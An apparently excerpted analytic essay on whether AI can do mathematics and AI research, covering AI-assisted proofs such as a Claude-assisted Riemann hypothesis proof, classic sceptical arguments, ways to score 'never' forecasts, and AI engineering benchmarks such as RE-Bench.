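On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel, advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings.

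Only part of the collection has been checked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within about a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own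 area. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof.

A Lean proof can also mislead if it does not match the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, the Hindustan Times reports.

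One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It is about the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that every point where this function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, has a "real part" of exactly 1/2. OpenAI claimed to have shown that none of these points has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean code. He developed the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

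Outsiders have checked this proof much more thoroughly than the October collection. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of definitions and theorems, certified it a day later. They confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis itself, not an easier statement that resembles it, and ran several independent proof checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's central checker in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Sutherland published a log of checks, and on 22 November some were still running, including a repeat with Lean's standard checker, but the completed ones had found no errors, according to *Гипотеза Римана*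 (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors either, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided by December whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president said the rules predate AI.

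This contradicts Lovelace's objection, read strictly, because nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis and so nobody knew how to order a machine to prove it. But Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards promising approaches, though he says that it far outpaced him near the end. People may also have been getting close on their own. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof after nearly twelve years of work without AI, and his former supervisor considered it credible, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

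A sceptic can still say that machines only recombine known ideas. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes Jonathan Keating of Oxford, who found that OpenAI's October result used many things people had already toyed with, but at first glance thought the ingredients of the full proof were "completely different". His Oxford colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of the proof is deep new theory and how much uses existing techniques. Mathematicians may need months or years to find out, since no human yet fully understands the proof. Until then, the claim that AI cannot create new theories remains open, though it is much narrower than Lovelace's.

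There is less evidence about whether AI can choose good questions. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the October problems itself, because they were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. Scientific American asked OpenAI about this and got no answer.

### Bodies and tacit skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human intelligence does not consist of following rules. A good driver or chess player sees at once what matters in a situation, and this sense of relevance comes from having a body, needs and years of practice. Writing it down as rules would require further rules for when to apply them, and so on without end. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the related point that we know more than we can tell, and he called this tacit knowledge.

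Programmers in Dreyfus's day mostly tried to write intelligence down as rules, and he was largely right that this would not give machines everyday common sense. His argument is weaker against machines that learn, because nobody has to state the rules for recognising a face if a system can learn to do it from millions of pictures. Dreyfus conceded in a later edition that some of his objections did not apply to such systems, but he doubted that, without human bodies and needs, they would generalise as people do. He may be right, but a system need not generalise exactly as people do to outperform them.

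In 1965 Dreyfus also stressed how poorly computers played chess, and two years later he lost to a program called Mac Hack. His defenders say that he had only described the programs of the time. If so, readers who took him to mean that computers would never play well misread him.

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought had had very little time to evolve. Walking feels easy because so much machinery in the brain does it for us. AI researchers now use the broader term "jagged capabilities" when a system does well at some tasks that seem hard and fails at some that seem easy.

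Moravec did not think the gap was permanent, and his explanation gives no reason why it should be. If anything, it supports Yudkowsky's point that evolution never equipped people for programming. The tacit part of AI research is judgement, which researchers acquire through years of projects and often can't explain. An AI system could conceivably learn it the same way, from the results of many experiments, though each experiment takes time and money.

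### Tasks that need a human by definition

Some tasks will stay human whatever machines can do. Chess engines have been stronger than every person for years, but only a person can be the human world champion. People watch the championship to see what a person can do under pressure, just as they watch sprinters even though cars are faster. A handwritten apology or a marriage vow also matters because of who makes it.

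A related argument is that some tasks need a person who can be held responsible. Patients may want a doctor who can answer for a decision, and a court needs someone it can punish. Digital Trends' *A.I. can do almost anything now* (2018) asks whether readers would rather have a computer than a human doctor tell them that they were dying. Many would choose the doctor, even if the computer phrased the news better.

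Claims of this kind may well hold for ever, but they don't show that AI lacks an ability. They follow from what the task is or from what people want, so no test could refute them. OpenAI's August mathematics shows that the ability to do the work can be separate from responsibility for it. The company says that its model generated the arguments and that its staff take responsibility for their correctness. Likewise, a sceptic could be right that only a person can be accountable for training a new AI system, even in a laboratory where machines do all the research and a person only approves it.

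Such a rule could still slow research down. If the accountable person had to understand every experiment before approving it, the laboratory could run experiments only as fast as she could understand them. But people would have chosen that limit, and a competitor or a government might choose differently.

### Claims about language models only

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects machines to surpass people eventually, though he is often taken for a sceptic about AI in general. He does not consider large language models a viable path to human-level intelligence, the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026. He thinks a machine needs a model of how the physical world behaves, learned largely from video and other sensory data, to predict the effects of its actions and plan.

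One of his arguments, from talks in 2023, is that a language model's errors accumulate as it writes one small piece of text at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* pieces stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 1% chance of error per piece, an answer of 100 pieces stays on course about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 pieces almost never does.

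The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Claude's work with Alpöge produced a proof of 17 million lines. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance that every line was right would be about one in 24 million. The proof still passes Lean's check, because Lean rejects invalid steps and the authors can then replace them. LeCun's argument is stronger where no such checker exists, which includes much of AI research.

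LeCun also made a prediction that was easier to test. In a January 2022 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, he said that a model trained on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering questions about situations like this. LeCun could reply that a correct answer in words doesn't show an understanding of physics, but he would then need another test of understanding.

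Anyone trying to refute the general claim would first have to define "language model". Current systems learn from images and their own attempts at problems as well as from text, and they use external tools. Without a definition, LeCun can credit any success to these additions, and his opponents can respond to any failure by saying that the next addition will fix it. A fair version of the claim might cover any system that acquires most of its knowledge by predicting text, whatever training comes afterwards. That version would be false if such a system could learn unfamiliar physical tasks with as little practice as a person needs, and plan ahead in new surroundings as reliably as a person does.

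AI research does not obviously require either, so LeCun could be right about human-level intelligence even if a language model became better than people at building AI. The relevant claim here is that language models will never do AI research as well as people, and evidence for or against it has to come from research tasks.

### How past predictions turned out

Sceptics have often been wrong about what machines would never do, but optimists have a poor record too. The best-known failed prediction of a limit is in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Pioneers of the field, including Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Geoffrey Hinton, made several forecasts of success that failed.

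| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1958 | Simon and Newell: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 29 years late |
| 1965 | Simon: within twenty years machines will be able to do any work a man can do | Failed |
| 1979 | Hofstadter: no program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Failed in 1997 |
| 2016 | Hinton: deep learning will outdo radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Failed on that schedule, and hospitals still train them |
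| 2018 | Digital Trends: machines cannot write funny jokes | Failed for short written jokes by 2024 |
| 2018 | Digital Trends: machines cannot write good novels, form creative strategies as great lawyers do, or show human compassion | No agreed test |
| 2018 | Digital Trends: robots cannot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen or beat a human sports team at a game like football | Seems to hold |
| 2025 | OpenAI staff: GPT-5 has found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems | False |

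Hofstadter did not rule out a chess program that could beat everyone, but he thought it would need general intelligence, and might then get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion without general intelligence. Hofstadter had assumed that a machine would need to play as people do, and any claim that a task requires some human quality may rest on a similar mistake.

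Luke Dormehl's 2018 press list was more modest than its headline. He warned that its entries were not "universal truths that can never change" and hoped to be wrong. On jokes, his challenge for AI was to write and deliver a three-minute routine that made half the audience laugh. In *How funny is ChatGPT?* (2024), Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz found that people rated ChatGPT's written jokes at least as funny as those by the human writers in their comparison. That undermines the general claim about jokes but doesn't meet Dormehl's challenge, because the study didn't involve performing them.

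The Erdős claim was false because GPT-5 had only found solutions that were already published. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant that he personally knew of no solution. Within a year OpenAI had real solutions to some open Erdős problems. So a false claim of success, like an old failure, is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

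The ARC-AGI tests show how quickly AI can close a gap with humans. François Chollet introduced the first in 2019 because he thought existing tests rewarded memorised skills. Each puzzle shows a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet expected that making language models bigger would not be enough to solve the puzzles, though he did not claim that no machine ever would. By 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

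ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, gives the player small games without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best of the leading AI models scored 0.5% at the start, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra's 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and is the right figure for comparisons between companies. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. The foundation does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

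It isn't clear whether these scores refute Chollet's expectation about language models. The systems that did well had additional training in working through problems step by step and used far more computation on each puzzle than earlier models did, so he can say that size alone was not enough. His claim, like LeCun's, depends on which systems it covers, and hardly anyone specifies that before the results come in.

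## How to test a "never" claim on the least impressive task first

Sceptics can make their claims much easier to test by naming, in advance, the least impressive task they are confident AI will not do. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers a question like this and described what happened in his 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.

### Yudkowsky's question

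Most of the panellists agreed that human-level AI was very far off. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do in the next two years. Nobody spoke at first. Eventually two panellists answered, more tentatively than when they had talked about the coming decades.

One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a good score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy. The best programs at the time got 50% to 60% right, and the panellist was confident that none would get 80% or 90% within two years.

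Both panellists' predictions held for the two years. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71% on Winograd schemas in February 2019, roughly when the time ran out, but another language model reached 90% that summer. No robot seems to have emptied dishwashers reliably by the deadline. Robot makers have since published videos of robots doing it, but the videos don't show how many plates the robots broke on other attempts.

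Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not come from any real model of progress. He argued that anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should find it easy to name something that will be impossible in two. This is a bit unfair to the panel. Finding the *least* impressive such task means searching through a huge number of tasks, which is hard to do on the spot. A wrong answer would also have been embarrassing, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room and might have set his staff to work on whatever they named. People can also know something about the long run without knowing much about the next two years, as with climate and weather. But these excuses apply much less to a sceptic who has weeks to think.

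Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought human-level AI was decades away, but others had made similar challenges to people who said "never". The physicist E. T. Jaynes recalled a 1948 lecture at which someone told the mathematician John von Neumann that machines could not really think. Von Neumann replied that if the listener would say precisely what a machine could not do, he could always make a machine that did it. A sceptic could answer that nobody can precisely describe the important abilities, but that answer, like Dreyfus's argument about rules, is weaker now that machines can learn.

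### Why start with an easy task

The claim that AI will never make a great scientific discovery might take a century to test. If a sceptic also thinks that AI cannot do something much simpler, we can test that claim sooner.

"Never" includes every date, so someone who is 90% sure that AI will never do a task must be at least 90% sure that it won't do it by the end of 2028. Someone who says that AI will never do AI research must think that it will always fail at some part, or at putting the parts together. They should be able to say where it will fail, and then look for the simplest example. If they can't name any example, it is hard to see what they are claiming.

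The forum thread *What's the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?* distinguishes impressive feats from surprising ones. An impressive feat would be economically useful, strikingly creative or as good as an expert's work. Reversing a long text would have been surprising for GPT-4, but hardly impressive. The least impressive task is therefore the one that looks easiest to people, which may not be the easiest for a machine.

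### Setting up the test

Suppose a sceptic claims that AI will never have research judgement as good as people's. An invented test might go as follows.

1. Name the task. A laboratory has tried pairs of training-data filters, first on small models and then on full-size ones. Given only the small-model results, the AI system has to predict which filter in each pair produced the better full-size model. The test has 100 pairs, all from unpublished work, so the system can't have read the answers.
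2. Set the human baseline. Twenty researchers, each with at least three years' experience of training language models, make the same predictions from the same records in two days. To pass, the AI system has to get at least ten more pairs right than the middle-ranking researcher, because a gap of two or three could easily be luck. It may not cost more than that researcher's wages.
3. Set the date, say 31 December 2028, and agree on which systems count. For a claim about all machines, any system counts. For a claim about language models, both sides need a definition first.
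4. Choose a judge whom both sides trust. The judge keeps the answers secret and settles in advance how many attempts the system gets and who writes its instructions.
5. State a probability. The sceptic might say there is a 90% chance that no system will pass by the date, and an opponent might say 40%.
6. Score the forecasts. A common method is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If no system passes, the sceptic scores (0.9 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.01 and the opponent 0.36. If one does, the sceptic scores 0.81 and the opponent 0.16.

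Informal forecasts often go wrong without these details. In an earlier thread, *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, one user discussed what the model could do with the right prompt, and another objected that this depended heavily on what counted as "the right prompt". The first user suggested asking a physics question 1,000 times and having people count the correct answers, with a pass mark of perhaps 95%. The thread also defined GPT-4 as a model released before the end of 2022 with at least ten times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-3. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* gives OpenAI's release date for GPT-4 as 14 March 2023, so a bet on those terms would not have covered it.

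Judges can disagree even about simple tasks. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when various tasks would become feasible, and in February 2023 a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities checked their forecasts in *scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*. The researcher decided that AI had not yet done one of the tasks, writing a high-school history essay that would get high grades. Commenters brought up a philosophy professor who had called a student's ChatGPT essay the best in the class. So the researcher had ChatGPT write about whaling and the industrial revolution and sent the essay to a history teacher, who gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. Two people who had judged the tasks also disagreed, at least at first, about whether AI could write good Python code.

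### How much the result should change minds

An onlooker might start out thinking the sceptic and the opponent are equally likely to be right. The sceptic put the chance of a pass by the date at 10%, and the opponent put it at 60%. If a system passes, that result was six times as likely on the opponent's view, so the odds move from even to six to one in the opponent's favour, and the sceptic has a one in seven chance of being right.

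| Result by the date | Sceptic's forecast | Opponent's forecast | Chance that the sceptic is right, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A system passes | 10% | 60% | 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.6) = 14% |
| No system passes | 90% | 40% | 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4) = 69% |

A pass changes more than a failure because it is what the sceptic was confident would not happen. If a system passed one test and then AI failed two others with the same forecasts, the sceptic's view would recover only to 46%. (This treats the tests as independent, which similar tasks would not quite be.)

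The test also needs a task on which the two sides disagree. If the opponent had put the chance of failure at 85%, a failure would raise the probability that the sceptic is right only from 50% to 51%. Sceptics can protect themselves by choosing tasks so hard that nobody expects AI to do them soon. Asking for the least impressive task discourages this.

### The GPT-4 forecasts of 2022

In August 2022 a user of LessWrong, a forum where many members follow AI, asked a version of Yudkowsky's question in the thread *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*. OpenAI had not yet released or described the model. Many people answered, some with probabilities, but nobody was chosen to judge the answers, so anyone scoring them now has to rely on tests that other people ran for other reasons.

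| GPT-4 will not be able to... | Confidence | GPT-4 | Systems in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| learn a new board game as well as an average beginner | about 90% | Forecast probably right | Unclear, but much better at unfamiliar games |
| contribute to the core thinking in AI programming | 95% | Probably wrong | Wrong |
| say what today's date is | 90% | Depends on the software around it | The same |
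| multiply five-digit numbers | not stated | Right, without tools | Can do it with a simple program |
| summarise a whole book in one go as well as a short essay | not stated | Right for most books | Can often read a whole book at once |

The board-game forecast was one of the most careful. The user specified a game about as complex as chess that GPT-4 had never seen, with the rules explained in text and perhaps pictures. The baseline was an average person learning the game the same way. GPT-4 could not have special training for the task. The user expected it to often fail even to make legal moves.

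Nobody seems to have run exactly this test. The closest evidence on GPT-4 is probably *GameBench* (Costarelli et al., 2024), which uses nine games whose strategies people rarely write about. GPT-4 did not match human players and, in the worst case, did worse than random moves. So the forecast was probably right, which would give it a Brier score of about 0.01. The same forecast about current systems would be much riskier after GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, although those are small puzzles rather than contests as complex as chess.

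The forecast about AI programming is the closest of these to the dispute over an intelligence explosion, and it turned out badly. *Eureka* (Ma et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions, the pieces of code that tell a simulated robot in training how well it is doing. GPT-4's reward functions worked better than those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. The forecaster could reply that people still chose the problem and built the system around GPT-4, and that writing reward functions is not "core" work. But if the forecast was wrong, its Brier score is about 0.90, the same as the combined score of ninety correct forecasts made with 90% confidence.

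The question about the date shows how easily a task can fail to test what it was meant to. GPT-4's training could not supply the current date, but OpenAI's chat service included it in the hidden instructions it gave the model. Whether GPT-4 passes depends on whether the test allows those instructions, and neither result reveals much about its intelligence.

One contributor to *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* estimated from the progress of earlier models that even 10% accuracy on five-digit products might take about 400 trillion parameters, more than 2,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. GPT-4 was as bad at multiplication as this forecaster expected. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) found that it got only 59% of three-digit products right. But AI companies found an easier way to get the right answers, by letting the model run a program. A forecast based on one method is a poor guide to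 what AI can do once engineers switch to another.

Other answers are impossible to score. One user imagined a review that described a café as pleasant and "entirely full of bees", and predicted that GPT-4, unlike a person, would not mention the bees in the next review. Someone else said they wouldn't mention the bees either, because the first customer had probably exaggerated. Without a human baseline, they could not settle the disagreement. Before GPT-4's release, the psychologist Gary Marcus made seven "dark predictions" about it in Communications of the ACM. He predicted that it "still won't really understand the world", which may be true, but no one could score that prediction without a test of real understanding.

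One user in the earlier thread also made a prediction that was clearly wrong. The user predicted that, after reading school science textbooks, GPT-4 would correctly answer at most half of the end-of-chapter questions, and only 1% of those that required more than recalling a fact or definition. *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* mentions OpenAI's report that GPT-4 got the highest possible mark in Advanced Placement biology, an exam for American high-school students that includes written answers.

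People who named specific weaknesses of GPT-3 did fairly well at predicting that GPT-4 would share them. If they had said that AI would never overcome those weaknesses, they would already have been wrong about several.

### Jagged capabilities

The method's main weakness is that AI may not master tasks in order of how impressive they look to people. If a system can fail an easy task and pass a hard one, its failure at the easy task does not show that it cannot do the hard one.

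The blogger nostalgebraist gave a good example in *gpt-4 prediction*, written shortly before GPT-4's release. GPT-3 translated many languages very well but could not understand Morse code, and neither could ChatGPT when the blogger checked. Morse would have been a natural answer to the LessWrong question, since a child can learn it from a chart. Nostalgebraist decided not to enter it because language models would presumably learn Morse at some size, and there was no particular reason to think that GPT-4 would be too small. Whether the prediction was right or wrong, it would have shown nothing about GPT-4 in general. The blogger added that GPT-3 had to be larger to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to translate well, and that a model could pass or fail the same task depending on irrelevant details of wording.

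Some of the LessWrong forecasters expected the same unevenness. One was about 85% confident that GPT-4 would fail to recognise a letter or figure drawn with typed characters, but would not have been surprised if it produced a new insight for a scientific paper.

(The one prediction that nostalgebraist did make was that GPT-4 would not be very useful. The post ended by saying that either this or OpenAI's forecast of dramatic revenue growth would almost certainly be false. The revenue grew dramatically.)

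The Morse example is a strong objection to treating any easy task as a stand-in for intelligence. The objection matters less when the easy task is part of the hard one. A system can do AI research without being able to read Morse, but if it cannot tell which of two experiments worked, it will need a person to tell it.

### The order researchers expected

AI Impacts has run four surveys that can be used to check whether experts can at least predict the order in which AI will master tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reported the first.

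The 2023 check of that first survey suggests that the respondents knew something about which tasks AI would do first, but not a lot. Their dates implied that AI would have done about nine of the 32 tasks by then, and the checker judged that it had done ten. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. When the checker shuffled the dates randomly among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. AI progressed faster than the respondents expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. The checker warned that the work was quick and partly subjective, and the comparison used only one random shuffle.

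The third survey looks worse in hindsight. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in autumn 2023. Each task had about 250 forecasts. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. These were among the tasks that respondents thought would take longest:

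| Task | Year with a 50% chance | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2035 | Disputed |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Apparently not done |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2042 | Disputed |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | Apparently done |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Done for the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician guiding the AI |

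The respondents expected AI to wire a house about ten years before it solved a Millennium Prize problem. Levent Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis came 24 years before their date for such a solution, while electricians' jobs still seem safe from AI, which is consistent with Moravec's paradox. Because AI's capabilities are jagged, a sceptic in 2023 would have been wrong to conclude from AI's inability to wire a house that the Riemann hypothesis was out of its reach for decades.

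Within mathematics, though, AI did the easier task first. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture about distances between points before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. This is only one case, but it suggests that an easy task is more informative when it is the same kind as the hard one. For example, predicting the result of a small experiment is a better first test of research judgement than emptying a dishwasher.

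The survey asked separately about four occupations, including AI research. It also asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could take over completely, and the largest group of answers, 91, fell under "Computer and Mathematical" jobs. People in most professions see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other people's, though AI researchers may also know best how hard their work is. The other answers don't show whether electricians, for example, would have named electrical work.

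The survey dates also depend heavily on how the question is put. In 2023, respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the gap. In the fourth survey, in December 2024, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known problems of expert surveys, and adds that participants may be unusually optimistic about their field. Portfolio notes that the fourth survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. This may bias the results in the other direction.

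Some forecasters now expect the automation of AI research far sooner than the surveys implied. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. The term means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. Few researchers claim that AI will never do this work. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which three (2.9%) thought AI would never be able to improve itself with little human help, and about a quarter thought it already could.

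The recent record gives some reason to distrust slow forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of progress and finds that AI experts, professional-standard forecasters and the public all expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short period, and a sceptic could reply that people who forecast fast progress will look good whenever progress is fast.

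### What a pass and a failure show

If an AI system passes, the claim that AI will never do that task is false. Whether the pass also counts against the broader claim depends on what the sceptic said beforehand. A sceptic who chose the prediction test because it needs real research judgement now has to accept that AI has some, or admit that the test did not measure it. One retreat is reasonable, since people often discover how a task works only when a machine does it. Yudkowsky warned that the first impressive-looking tasks AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, and chess was a good example. But a sceptic who names a new task after every pass is losing the argument. If the tests are independent, three passes in a row would, given the forecasts above, lower the probability of the sceptic's view from 50% to less than 1%.

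A system can also pass because it was trained for the test, which was the worry with Hassabis in the room. The judge can reduce this risk by holding back some tasks of the same kind, taken from a different laboratory and perhaps about training methods instead of filters. If the system does well on those too, it has probably learned more than one trick.

A failure is much weaker evidence for "never", because people who think AI will do the task *eventually* also expect failures at first. Suppose one person says "never" and another says "in about twenty years", and the second gives a 95% chance that no system will pass by 2028. If none does, the probability of "never" rises from 50% to only 51%. The 69% in the table came from comparing "never" with the view of someone who expected a pass soon. Stronger evidence for "never" would be system after system failing the same easy task for many years,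 even as laboratories tried hard to solve it with new methods as well as larger models, and AI learned to do the most similar tasks.

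## Tests on well-defined AI engineering tasks

If people who predict an intelligence explosion are right, AI should surpass humans first at engineering tasks whose results a computer can check. Persistent failure at these tasks would be strong evidence against their prediction.

### How such a test works

In a good test, the AI system gets a computer, starting code, written instructions and a limit on time, computing power or both. It works as an agent, meaning it can write files, run programs, read the results and try again without a person's help. At the end, a program scores its work. The testers also give people the same task and the same computer, and use their scores as a baseline for comparison.

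METR built *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a well-known test of this kind with seven tasks. One is to speed up a language model's training program without changing the model it produces. Another is to write a fast kernel, a small program that does one calculation on a graphics chip. A third is to repair a model after someone has scrambled part of it. In a fourth, the engineer or agent must use small experiments alone to predict the best settings for a much larger training run.

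These results come in different units, so METR puts them on a common scale. The starting code scores 0, a strong solution that METR prepared in advance scores 1, and better solutions can score above 1. METR recruited 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting code in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat METR's solution in 24%.

| Total time per task | Result in 2024 |
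| --- | --- |
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher than the best agents |
| 32 hours | The experts scored about twice as high as the best agents |

Agents could divide their time into several attempts and keep the best one. For example, they could split eight hours into sixteen half-hour attempts. The 32-hour human scores likewise combine separate eight-hour attempts, since nobody worked on a task for 32 hours.

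The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which helped them most at the start, while the experts were still reading the code. One agent also wrote a faster kernel than any expert did. But the experts made better use of additional time, so in 2024, whether AI or people did better at these tasks depended on how long they had.

The experts in RE-Bench were new to each task, and an engineer who had worked with the same code for a year would probably have done better in the first two hours. Seven tasks are also a small sample of AI engineering. But RE-Bench compared humans and AI under nearly equal conditions, which many later tests do not.

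### Faster training code

Anthropic has given successive Claude models the same task of speeding up code that trains a small language model. The company estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4x speed-up. Claude's speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x by April 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026).

This is strong evidence that AI has surpassed a good engineer working for a day on this task, but it doesn't show that Claude is thirteen times as good as the engineer. If the original program takes 100 minutes, a 4x speed-up saves 75 minutes and a 52x speed-up saves about 98. The baseline also covers only eight hours of work, so it doesn't show what the engineer could achieve in a month.

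Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* reports that Claude can accelerate training code by about 52x, but this figure does not apply to training code in general. A company's main training programs are much larger than the code tested, and its engineers have usually spent years making them more efficient. If they have already found most of the possible savings, neither engineers nor AI can make those programs 52 times as fast.

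The NanoGPT speedrun offers a tougher comparison with humans. In this public contest, begun in 2024, competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. They build on each other's code, and by late 2025 they had cut the record from 45 minutes to less than three. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), Zhao and colleagues gave AI agents one record-holding program at a time and asked them to reproduce the next improvement. The agents struggled even when the researchers described the improvement.

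Machine Heart reports that by 2026 an automated research system from the company Recursive Superintelligence had achieved the best results yet on the speedrun and two other benchmarks. Beating a record that many people have worked on is more impressive than beating one engineer on an unfamiliar problem. However, anyone who enters the contest can start from the previous record, so much of the system's success may come from the work of earlier entrants.

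### OpenAI's tests for self-improvement

OpenAI uses tests like these to decide how carefully it must handle a new model. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, and that a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had not reached it. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the card quotes its descriptions of five tests.

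| Test | What the model has to do | What the test measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal Research Debugging | Read the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment | Whether it identifies the cause |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a kernel for an OpenAI chip | Whether the kernel is faster than a reference version and gives the same output |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model from scratch | How far it cuts the time needed to reach a set accuracy |
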